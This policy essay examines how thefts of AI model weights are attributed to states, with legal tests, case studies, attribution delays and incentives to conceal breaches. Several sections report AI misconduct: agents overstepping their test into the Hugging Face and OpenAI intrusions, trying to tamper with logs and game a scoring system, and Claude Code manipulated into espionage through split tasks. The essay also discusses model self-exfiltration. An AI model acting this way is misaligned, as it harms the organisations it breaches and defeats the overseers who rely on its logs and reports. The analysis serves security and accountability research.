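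The International Court of Justice holds states responsible for the acts of private groups only in narrow circumstances. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan contras and helped to select their targets, but that this was not enough to make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test for organised military groups, "overall control", but the International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. A government that pays a hacking group and shelters it from prosecution may therefore not be legally responsible for the group's theft of a model, unless someone can show that the government ordered or directed it.

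Even a theft by a state's own officers might not break international law, which has no general ban on peacetime spying. States also disagree about whether breaking into computers abroad is in itself a violation of sovereignty. An agreement on stolen weights would have to settle whether such a theft is unlawful before it could justify penalties.

Governments have agreed, on paper, to be careful about accusing each other. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, recommended that states consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. The group added that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and that an attack coming from a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state. The norm is voluntary and does not specify how much evidence to publish. Britain's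 attorney general argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige an accuser to publish any.

### How investigators get it wrong

The best-known false flag in hacking was the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. During the opening ceremony, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' website and Wi-Fi. Security companies soon found apparent links to North Korea, China and Russia. The strongest clue was the program's "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which exactly matched the header in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then noticed that the header described a compiler from the 1990s, while the rest of the program contained features of a much later one, which showed that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. In 2020 US prosecutors charged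 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the attack.

A header is easy to copy, so even an exact match was weak evidence of who had written the program. A record of using the same servers in many operations is much harder to fake. If three companies report a North Korean link and all rely on the same header, investigators should count their reports as one piece of evidence.

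A clue can point to the wrong culprit even when nobody meant it to mislead. EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, leaked in April 2017. North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack the following month, and Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya in June. Servers can also mislead. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over Iranian hackers' infrastructure and used it to spy on victims. An investigator who correctly traced those machines to Iran would have blamed the wrong country.

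Criminals also sell access. One person may break into a developer's network, sell the login on a forum, and never learn that the buyer copied the weights. Evidence about the original break-in would then lead to the seller rather than the buyer.

Stolen weights can also pass from the thief to someone else. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of software exploits, for what the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as the theft and resale of American cyber tools. The thief was Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence company L3Harris, who pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Anyone who found the tools with one of the broker's customers might have assumed that the customer had stolen them.

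A state found running a stolen model could have bought it rather than stolen it. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, buying the copy would not normally make the theft an act of that state. Article 11 covers a state that acknowledges someone else's conduct and adopts it as its own, but a secret buyer has not done this. If governments want to hold buyers responsible, they will need a separate rule against knowingly possessing stolen weights.

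### The case against Linwei Ding

An insider is usually easier to identify than a hacker, because the employer has a list of everyone with access. But linking the insider to a state may be no easier, as US prosecutors found in their case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google.

In the spring of 2022 Ding began copying information from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. The total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains large models. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking weights, but they alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office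 while Ding was in China, which is a reason to check badge records against camera footage.

There was little doubt about who took the files or which machines were involved. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Judge Vince Chhabria had already ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had less to prove about China's role than a court would require under Article 8.

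In August, The Standard reported, Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent but left the theft convictions in place. The problem was that Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, and the evidence of wanting to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October. Prosecutors argued that Ding had formed the plan by May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to a personal laptop, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented this to the jury as a theft. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge accepted that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" but found that this did not prove collusion with the Chinese government.

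Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

On October 19, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Shanghai company that Ding founded, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three related Chinese entities. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department found Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft. The finding does not address whether Beijing ordered the theft. The sanctions suggest that governments can act against the beneficiaries of a theft on much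 less evidence than they would need to prove a state's role.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looked at first like an attack by unknown criminals or spies. When Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, the company could not name the intruder. It had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, apparently using software built for security research. It did not know which model powered the agents, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model. It reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside specialists. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

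Hugging Face got some of its best evidence from outside its own network. The agents had taken over a poorly protected application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base. By matching them with its own logs, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to its technical timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to decipher most of these payloads after Anthropic's Opus and Fable models had refused much of the forensic work.

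Most of the usual clues were of little help. The attack ran on short-lived sandboxes, a stranger's application and public web services. The choice of target was more useful. The only customer content that the agents accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI hacking ability. These would be far more useful to an AI system taking the tests than to spies or extortionists, which in hindsight pointed to AI developers and researchers. But Hugging Face published this detail only after OpenAI had come forward, so it is unclear how much Hugging Face had worked out by July 16.

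OpenAI initially thought it might be a victim, and on July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, the internal software store that OpenAI's agents had already compromised. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had triggered this alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its connection to the break-in if its agents had not misbehaved again that day.

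Three matches then connected the two investigations:

1. OpenAI's investigators traced files to a storage account at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. It had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them.
2. Hugging Face had come across the same storage account in its own investigation.
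3. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

OpenAI realised during the call about the credentials that it was investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Each match alone could have had another explanation. Two intruders can find the same leaked passwords or use the same hijacked account, and the hostname might have meant that one attacker had hit both companies. Together, the matches were much harder to explain any other way, and OpenAI could check them against records of what its agents had done.

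On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The later technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also attributes individual actions to one model or the other. For example, a GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset.

The admission was credible because it was so damaging to OpenAI, but outsiders had few ways to check the details. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*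 (2026). They concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, and could not query the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI found everything its models had done.

### When the culprit may be an AI system

In the Hugging Face case, the second finding required investigators to determine both which model had acted and whether any person had told it to. OpenAI had instructed the agents to find and exploit security flaws in a test, but it describes the attack on Hugging Face as unintended. If a researcher had secretly ordered the same attack, the network traffic would have looked much the same.

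Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its timeline, told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a simulation that changed nothing. This suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but a careful human operator could have told them to avoid it. Their instructions, written reasoning and training history are better evidence of their purpose, but all of this belongs to the developer, which has an obvious interest in whether the agents' actions are found to be accidental or ordered.

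The agents may also have interfered with the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they tried to tamper with logs while trying to get the test's scoring system to accept their cheating. A model that copied out its own weights might also tamper with logs to hide the copy. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. For an emergency trigger, it would be most useful for these researchers to see the original instructions and logs that the model could never change.

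After a self-exfiltration, who owns the computers running the copy may matter more than how the model got out. The owner could be an accomplice who offered the model a server, a cloud company unaware of the copy, or a state that found the copy and kept it. Investigators would have to treat the escape and the later possession as separate events, because different parties may be responsible for each.

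No international court has decided how Article 8, which refers to a "person or group of persons", applies to AI agents. If an intelligence agency runs the agents, the state is probably responsible for what they do, as it would be for its officers' use of any other tool. A state is not responsible for what a private company's model does merely because the company is based there. States could exploit this difference by letting private firms run their agents, or by calling a deliberate theft an accident.

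### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

Anthropic faced the opposite problem in 2025. It knew the hackers had used its own model, but it had to work out who they were. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, stated with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The hackers had persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for security companies and splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

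As the provider, Anthropic could read the hackers' requests and had their account records. These were excellent evidence of what the hackers did and which organisations they targeted. They may also have been good evidence of who the hackers were, since account records can include payments and connection addresses. But the public report did not explain how Anthropic had linked the accounts to a Chinese state sponsor. Security researchers complained that it also left out the usual technical indicators, such as addresses and file signatures, which other defenders could have looked for in their own systems. Some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic described.

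Anthropic may have withheld evidence because publishing it could have shown the hackers which mistakes gave them away, or exposed their victims. The attribution may well be correct, since the targets included technology companies and government agencies, which fit state espionage, but they would fit espionage by several states. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic's "high confidence" meets the definition in the American guide, or whether any government had confirmed the link privately. If a developer published no more evidence than this when accusing a foreign state of stealing its weights, a panel should treat the accusation as a lead and ask to see the account records.

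### An independent attribution body

Several proposals would take such judgements away from the accusers. In 2016 Microsoft suggested an international forum of experts from governments, companies and universities. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND report by John Davis and colleagues, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Technical, legal and policy experts from companies and universities would investigate major attacks with the victims' cooperation, and publish their findings and methods so that others could check them. The report excluded governments from formal membership because many countries would distrust a verdict that an interested state had helped to write.

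Independence would not give the consortium better evidence. A cooperative victim could share its logs and any malware, and security firms could compare these with earlier cases. Records from hosting companies and currency exchanges often require a court order. Intelligence agencies would rarely share intercepts or reports from human sources, and the consortium could not publish them if they did. The consortium could therefore often identify the machines used and sometimes a known group, but seldom the state behind the group. It would rely mostly on technical traces, which are the easiest evidence for an intruder to forge. This is a serious weakness, but forgeries can be detected, as Kaspersky showed when it exposed the one in Olympic Destroyer by examining the malware itself.

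In 2018 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons authorised it to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators later found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out several, even though Syria's government would not cooperate. The investigators could interview witnesses and analyse bomb fragments, but a theft of weights may have no witnesses outside the thief's organisation, and copying the files leaves the originals in place.

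The Hugging Face case suggests a more modest role for a body. With only Hugging Face's evidence, the body might have traced the activity only to an unidentified AI system. The rest of the evidence was in OpenAI's records, but OpenAI did not yet know to search them. The body could have found the match without intercepting anyone's communications if it had had the right to send every frontier developer the same list of stolen credentials, storage accounts and hostnames, and to require a prompt search. It would also need access to the resulting records, since METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI let them see.

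The same search would help after a theft of weights if the thief had used a rented server, a commercial AI model or another company's network. It would help little if the thief was an intelligence service that used only its own machines. In that case the body could report what it knew about the machines and the people, with its confidence in each finding, without naming the state.

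## How long attribution takes

How long it takes to attribute a cyberattack depends heavily on whose attribution is counted. The NotPetya malware struck on June 27, 2017. Three days later the Slovak security company ESET linked it to a hacking group, and a day after that Ukraine's security service blamed Russia. Britain and the United States accused the Russian military after 233 days. The EU imposed sanctions after three years, and American prosecutors charged Russian officers a few months later.

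After a theft of weights, the developer must first notice the intrusion, which may take longer than any later step. A private company may then name a culprit well before any government does.

### From entry to discovery

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions investigated by Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

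The overall median is a poor guide to weight theft because it includes ransomware, and extortionists want their victims to know about them. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers told the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases. Someone who has copied a model gains nothing by announcing it. The 122-day figure is a better guide to theft by either an outside intelligence service or an employee hired under a false name.

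Even 122 days may be too low, since it covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) cites the hotel company Marriott, whose 2014 breach came to light in 2018. Mandiant also investigated intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which they installed on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. They stayed for 393 days on average. Victims who keep logs for only 90 days, as is common, cannot tell how such an intruder got in, and a full year of logs would still miss the first four weeks of an average case. Some of these intruders also cleared the logs.

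Detection is improving a little. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, compared with 43 percent in 2024. But dwell time covers only the period before someone notices the intruder, and the developer may need weeks or months more to work out whether the intruder stole the weights.

### From discovery to a company's attribution

Security companies can attribute attacks very quickly. When the hack of the US Democratic National Committee became public on June 14, 2016, CrowdStrike blamed two Russian groups the same day. The US government took another 115 days to attribute it. Microsoft disclosed the attack on its Exchange email software on March 2, 2021, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group the same day. Researchers found links between the WannaCry malware and North Korea's Lazarus group almost immediately, according to The Hill's *WH*.

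When a company attributes a breach on the day it becomes public, it has usually been investigating in private already. CrowdStrike had been working on the Democratic National Committee breach for about six weeks. Companies also tend to make narrower accusations than governments do. ESET tied NotPetya to a group it called TeleBots, without showing who employed the group. When the security company FireEye exposed the SolarWinds espionage campaign in December 2020, it gave the intruders a provisional label and named no country.

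Companies also made the attributions in the two AI cases with clear dates. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign run through Claude in mid-September 2025 and publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group on November 13, about two months later. On July 21, 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. Few victims can expect an answer that quickly, because the responsible party rarely searches its own records and admits its role.

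### From discovery to a government's accusation

The table covers eight well-known attacks. It shows the time between the day each attack became public and the day a government formally accused another state or its officers.

| Attack | Became public | Formal accusation | Accused | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange | February 21, 2025 | February 26, 2025, by the FBI | North Korea | 5 |
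| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014, by the FBI | North Korea | 25 |
| Viasat, a satellite operator | February 24, 2022 | May 10, 2022, by the EU, Britain, the US and others | Russia | 75 |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | April 15, 2021, by the US and allies | Russia | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021 | July 19, 2021, by the US and allies | China | 139 |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | December 19, 2017, by the US | North Korea | 221 |
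| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018, by Britain and the US | Russia | 233 |
| Equifax, a credit bureau | September 7, 2017 | February 10, 2020, by US prosecutors | Chinese military officers | 886 |

The delays range from five days to nearly two and a half years, with a median of 131 days. The WannaCry dates come from the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). For NotPetya, The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* gives the attack date, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the American accusation followed the British one within hours.

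The median depends on what counts as an accusation. Three of the attacks had prompted earlier official statements. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya after four days, a British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry after 168, and American agencies called the SolarWinds intruders "likely Russian in origin" after 23. With these dates in the table, the median drops to 50 days. A panel that only needs to find something more likely than not might reasonably act on a statement like the SolarWinds one. Governments that want to impose sanctions would probably wait for the formal accusation.

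Most of the attacks in the table were also impossible to overlook, because they disabled computers or, in Bybit's case, emptied an account of about $1.5 billion. The Equifax, SolarWinds and Exchange intruders quietly took data, which is much closer to a theft of weights. The accusation in the Equifax case came 886 days after disclosure and about 1,000 days after the intruders' first known activity. The same intervals were 123 and about 590 days for SolarWinds, and 139 and about 200 days for Exchange.

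Distillation has also been slow to attribute. In September 2026, American agencies accused six China-based AI firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The earliest public suspicions concerned activity in late 2024, almost two years earlier.

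### Why averages mislead

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project, has a much larger sample than the eight famous cases. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Its *Attribution Tracker*, which covers attributions the project has recorded since 2022, shows that most come within four months of an incident's start, although some take 50 months or longer.

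Four months is close to the median in the table, but the two figures measure different things. EuRepoC measures from the start of the incident, so its delays include dwell time. It also counts every attribution separately, including reports by security companies and claims of responsibility by the hackers. Hackers who claim an attack do so quickly, which lowers the typical delay. Official accusations and criminal charges take longer, according to EuRepoC.

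The tracker also shows attribution getting faster over time. Some of this is probably real, since governments and companies have better tools and more experience. But part of it could appear even if attribution were no faster, because the data leave out incidents that haven't been attributed yet. Suppose half of all attributions take two months and the other half take thirty. For incidents that began six months ago, the average delay would appear to be two months, because the slow half wouldn't be attributed for another two years.

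Cases that nobody ever attributes are a more serious problem, because they have no delay to record and so are left out of the average. Adding four attacks that were never attributed would raise the table's median from 131 days to 227, and adding seven would raise it to 886. Nobody knows how many such cases are missing, particularly among thefts the victim never noticed.

The table covers famous attacks, so it probably understates the delay for an ordinary intrusion. Governments put their best investigators on attacks that close hospitals or embarrass a film studio. A publicly known theft of a frontier model would get at least as much attention as the Sony attack did, and attributing it might well take less time than the median. That attention would not shorten the time before anyone discovers the theft.

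### What makes an accusation faster or slower

Investigators work fastest when they already know the group. In a statement on the Sony case, published in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI cited code, encryption methods and internet addresses that it had linked to North Korea before the attack. Sony had also reported the intrusion within hours. The New York Times later reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. A new group, or a known one that built new tools for a single operation, would give investigators much less to compare. The most capable states are the most likely to make that effort to steal a frontier model's weights.

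Every transfer of the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit appeared on a public ledger, so analysts could watch the thieves move the funds and compare the addresses with those from earlier North Korean thefts. The FBI also had reason to hurry, because it wanted exchanges to block the money before the thieves could spend it. Copying stolen weights from one private computer to another leaves no such public trail.

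The Equifax hackers routed their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. American prosecutors needed evidence against four named officers that they could in principle present in court, and gathering it takes longer than reaching an intelligence judgement. CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* calculated that, in the October 2020 case against six Russian officers, which included NotPetya, the charges came an average of about three years after the crimes. It suggested that hackers who expect such delays may choose larger and more ambitious operations.

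Protecting sources can delay an accusation even when the evidence is good. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), on Russian interference in the 2016 election, explains that agencies can rarely reveal the precise basis of their findings without endangering their ability to collect more intelligence. An agency with a spy in the thief's organisation may prefer to leave the theft unattributed, or it may spend weeks looking for other evidence that supports the same conclusion and is safe to publish.

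Allies add time because each wants to examine the evidence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in Axios' *The hacker blame game isn't working anymore* (2024) that smaller countries in particular want to be sure because they fear retaliation against their own networks. Microsoft blamed China for the Exchange attack on the first day, but the US government and a coalition that included the EU and NATO took more than four months to do the same. In August 2024, the US acted without a coalition and took little more than a week to blame Iran for hacking presidential campaigns.

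The EU is even slower. *Attribution* (2021), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, examined five attacks and found that months or years passed between an incident and EU sanctions. Only a few member states can investigate such attacks themselves, and the others depend heavily on American and British intelligence. Sanctions then need a unanimous vote and must be able to survive a challenge in the EU's courts. An emergency agreement that required every party to endorse an attribution would have the same problems, and its members would trust each other less.

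Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan and found that the four increasingly coordinated them with like-minded countries. Truly joint accusations remain rare. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026) found only twenty between 2015 and 2025.

The best systematic evidence suggests that diplomacy does not determine when governments make accusations. In *Strategic Publicity?*, a Stanford University thesis, Lee (2021) collected US accusations against other states from 2010 to 2020 and found that relations with the accused state, domestic politics and earlier attribution by a company had no systematic effect on timing. Two case studies, on Iranian and Russian operations, suggested that the habits and needs of the accusing agency mattered more. A government might still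 delay an accusation until after a summit, or save it for the day it announces sanctions, and SWP gives a political crisis as one reason for a state to stay silent.

These findings are compatible. Lee studied only the timing of accusations the US government made, so the data cannot show how often diplomacy kept it from making one. A single agency may also issue a technical warning on its own schedule, while a joint condemnation by thirty countries has to go through each country's foreign ministry.

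### Governments that knew before they spoke

Investigators can reach an answer months before a government makes a public accusation, as happened with WannaCry. Concord Monitor's *NSA links cyberattack to Pyongyang* (2017) reported that by early June 2017, about four weeks after the outbreak, the NSA had linked the attack to North Korea's spy agency with "moderate confidence" in an unpublished assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view, according to The Washington Times (2017). The White House accused North Korea in December, more than six months after the NSA's assessment.

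Part of the delay came from uncertainty: the government had only moderate confidence at first, and the early evidence pointed to a group of hackers more clearly than to the people who gave the orders. By December, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, was willing to say that North Korea's government had directed the attack. Asked whether the US had been too slow, Bossert answered that it was more important "to do it right and not to do it fast".

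That explanation accounts for less of the delay with NotPetya. The CIA concluded with "high confidence" in November 2017 that Russia was behind the attack, according to The Washington Times (2018), which cited an earlier Washington Post report. The public accusation came on February 15, so between 77 and 106 of the 233 days passed after the CIA had reached its conclusion. Some of this time may have been spent consulting allies. The Australian Government (2018) joined the accusation the next day and mentioned its consultations with the United States and Britain. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* presents the accusation as Britain's decision to show it would not tolerate such attacks, which is a matter of policy as much as evidence.

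The gap was even wider after the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Despite the false clues pointing to North Korea, unnamed American officials told The Washington Post within about two weeks that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Formal charges followed in October 2020, 983 days after the attack.

The public record gives an upper limit on how long governments take to identify an attacker. A panel with access to unpublished assessments could have had a usable answer on WannaCry in one month instead of seven, if the NSA had been willing to share it. Governments would probably not give such material to an international panel, but they do have one incentive to name an attacker early. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* notes that, in the NSA's experience, defenders respond faster when the agency specifies which adversary is exploiting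 a flaw.

### Whether AI shortens the investigation

The best evidence from 2026 is the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts and detected the intruder within days by combining several signals, much faster than the median Mandiant reports. AI then cut the analysis of the attack from days to hours.

That is a real gain, but it sped up work that was already fairly quick. The evidence that identified the culprit was on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face could not have found it by reading its own logs faster. AI could help more where investigators have too much material, for example by comparing new malware with every known sample or searching years of traffic records for one address.

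If AI had given the NSA its June assessment of WannaCry on the first day, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the accusation would still have taken more than six months. AI might also have shortened the later work of raising confidence, though it cannot recruit a spy or persuade an ally. Attackers will also use AI to vary their methods and plant false clues, so its net effect on attribution is uncertain. AI looks more likely to shorten dwell time, because an AI monitor can examine far more alerts than a human team.

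### The thief's timetable

Copying a frontier model can take only hours, and the next table allows a week for a well-equipped state to get the copy running. The table also assumes that the thief copies the weights soon after getting in and that the developer announces the theft the day it finds out.

| Scenario | Discovery | Government accusation | Use of the model before the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
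| The developer notices at once, and attribution is as fast as for Bybit | Day 0 | Day 5 | None |
| Median dwell time for espionage, then the median delay for the eight attacks | Day 122 | Day 253 | About 8 months |
| Both delays as long as for SolarWinds | Day 466 | Day 589 | About 19 months |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because adding two medians does not give the median of the total. An intruder may need weeks to reach the weights after getting in, or may send them out slowly to avoid notice, and either delay would leave less time to use the model before attribution. Even if these delays totaled three months, the thief would have had the model for about five months before any government named the culprit.

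That is long enough to find and exploit many software flaws. It is also a large part of a stolen model's useful life, because open-weight models may have caught up by the time anyone is accused.

Nearly half of the 253 days pass before anyone discovers the theft. Cutting this dwell time from 122 days to two weeks would save slightly more time than cutting the government's delay from 131 days to one month. Developers could work on reducing dwell time without a treaty. A security company might recognise the group within days of the discovery, long before a government is ready to name the state behind it.

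An accusation after eight months could still be useful against the slower harms, which require thousands of chips, because governments that knew which state had the weights could try to restrict its chip supply.

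## Why developers, governments and accused states may hide or deny a theft

The developer and its government may both prefer to keep the theft quiet, and the state that holds the copy has little reason to admit anything. The thief's timetable, however, is based on the developer announcing the theft on the day it finds out.

### The developer

Investors value a frontier developer largely because nobody else has its best model. News of a theft would lower that value, and customers who trust the company with their secrets might leave. Shareholders could sue over the loss, and people harmed by use of the stolen copy could sue later and cite the company's admission as evidence. Regulators might demand expensive security work that rivals would not have to pay for. An early announcement would mostly benefit others, such as software makers who could fix flaws in their products before the thief used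 the model to find them.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, estimated how much companies hide, using 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In the "disclosed" cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In the "withheld" cases, the company knew about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider discovered it. In the rest, an outsider revealed the attack and the company called the damage immaterial or ignored the report. The researchers then compared each company's share price with the market.

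| Group | Attacks | Share price against the market, first three days | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

The bigger fall in market value for withheld attacks could mean that companies hide the more severe attacks, or that investors punish concealment. Two other measures favour the first explanation, though neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, compared with 4.32 for disclosed ones. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81 percent of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones, but only 32 cases had an estimate.

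Amir and colleagues also calculated when disclosure becomes worthwhile. If a company says nothing, investors should mark its shares down by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the damage they would expect from a hidden one. A manager gains by disclosing only if the actual damage is smaller than this markdown. The researchers assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that limit, so the limit is twice the average disclosed loss:

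chance of a hidden attack = (2 × 0.72) / 3.56 = 40%

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that it happened. The figure is rough, because the 0.72 percent fall is not statistically different from zero and the sample leaves out every attack that stayed hidden. But a theft of weights is probably easier to hide than most attacks in the sample, because it leaves customers no sign such as a fraudulent card charge. With no confirmed theft on record, few investors would put the chance that a particular developer is hiding one near 40 percent.

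Fear of lawsuits may lead companies either to hide an attack or to disclose it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the same researchers suggest that this fear is probably the real reason for silence, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet high-tech companies, which they treat as the most exposed to lawsuits, made up 22 percent of the companies that disclosed attacks and only 9 percent of those that withheld them. High-tech companies may fear a worse lawsuit if concealment is discovered, or they may be quicker to understand an attack.

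OpenAI's handling of a 2023 intrusion into its messaging system shows how a company can justify keeping a breach secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

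OpenAI may have been right that the breach had no foreign sponsor, but a company can seldom rule one out by itself, and OpenAI gave up its best chance of checking by not involving the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking other information. Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that the security warnings had caused it. The public learned of the breach about fifteen months after the staff did.

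In January 2010, Google announced that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and that the same campaign had hit at least twenty other large companies. Later press reports put the total at more than thirty. A few, including Adobe and Intel, acknowledged that they had been attacked but gave little detail, and most said nothing. Google used the announcement to explain why it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, so it had a reason to publicize the attack that the other victims lacked. In 2013, The Washington Post reported that the hackers had also reached a database of American surveillance orders, which Google had not disclosed in its announcement.

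American securities law now makes it riskier for listed companies to stay silent about a theft. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 requires them to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but a developer unsure whether its weights were stolen could spend weeks investigating first. The rule covers only companies that report to the SEC, so it does not apply to privately held developers.

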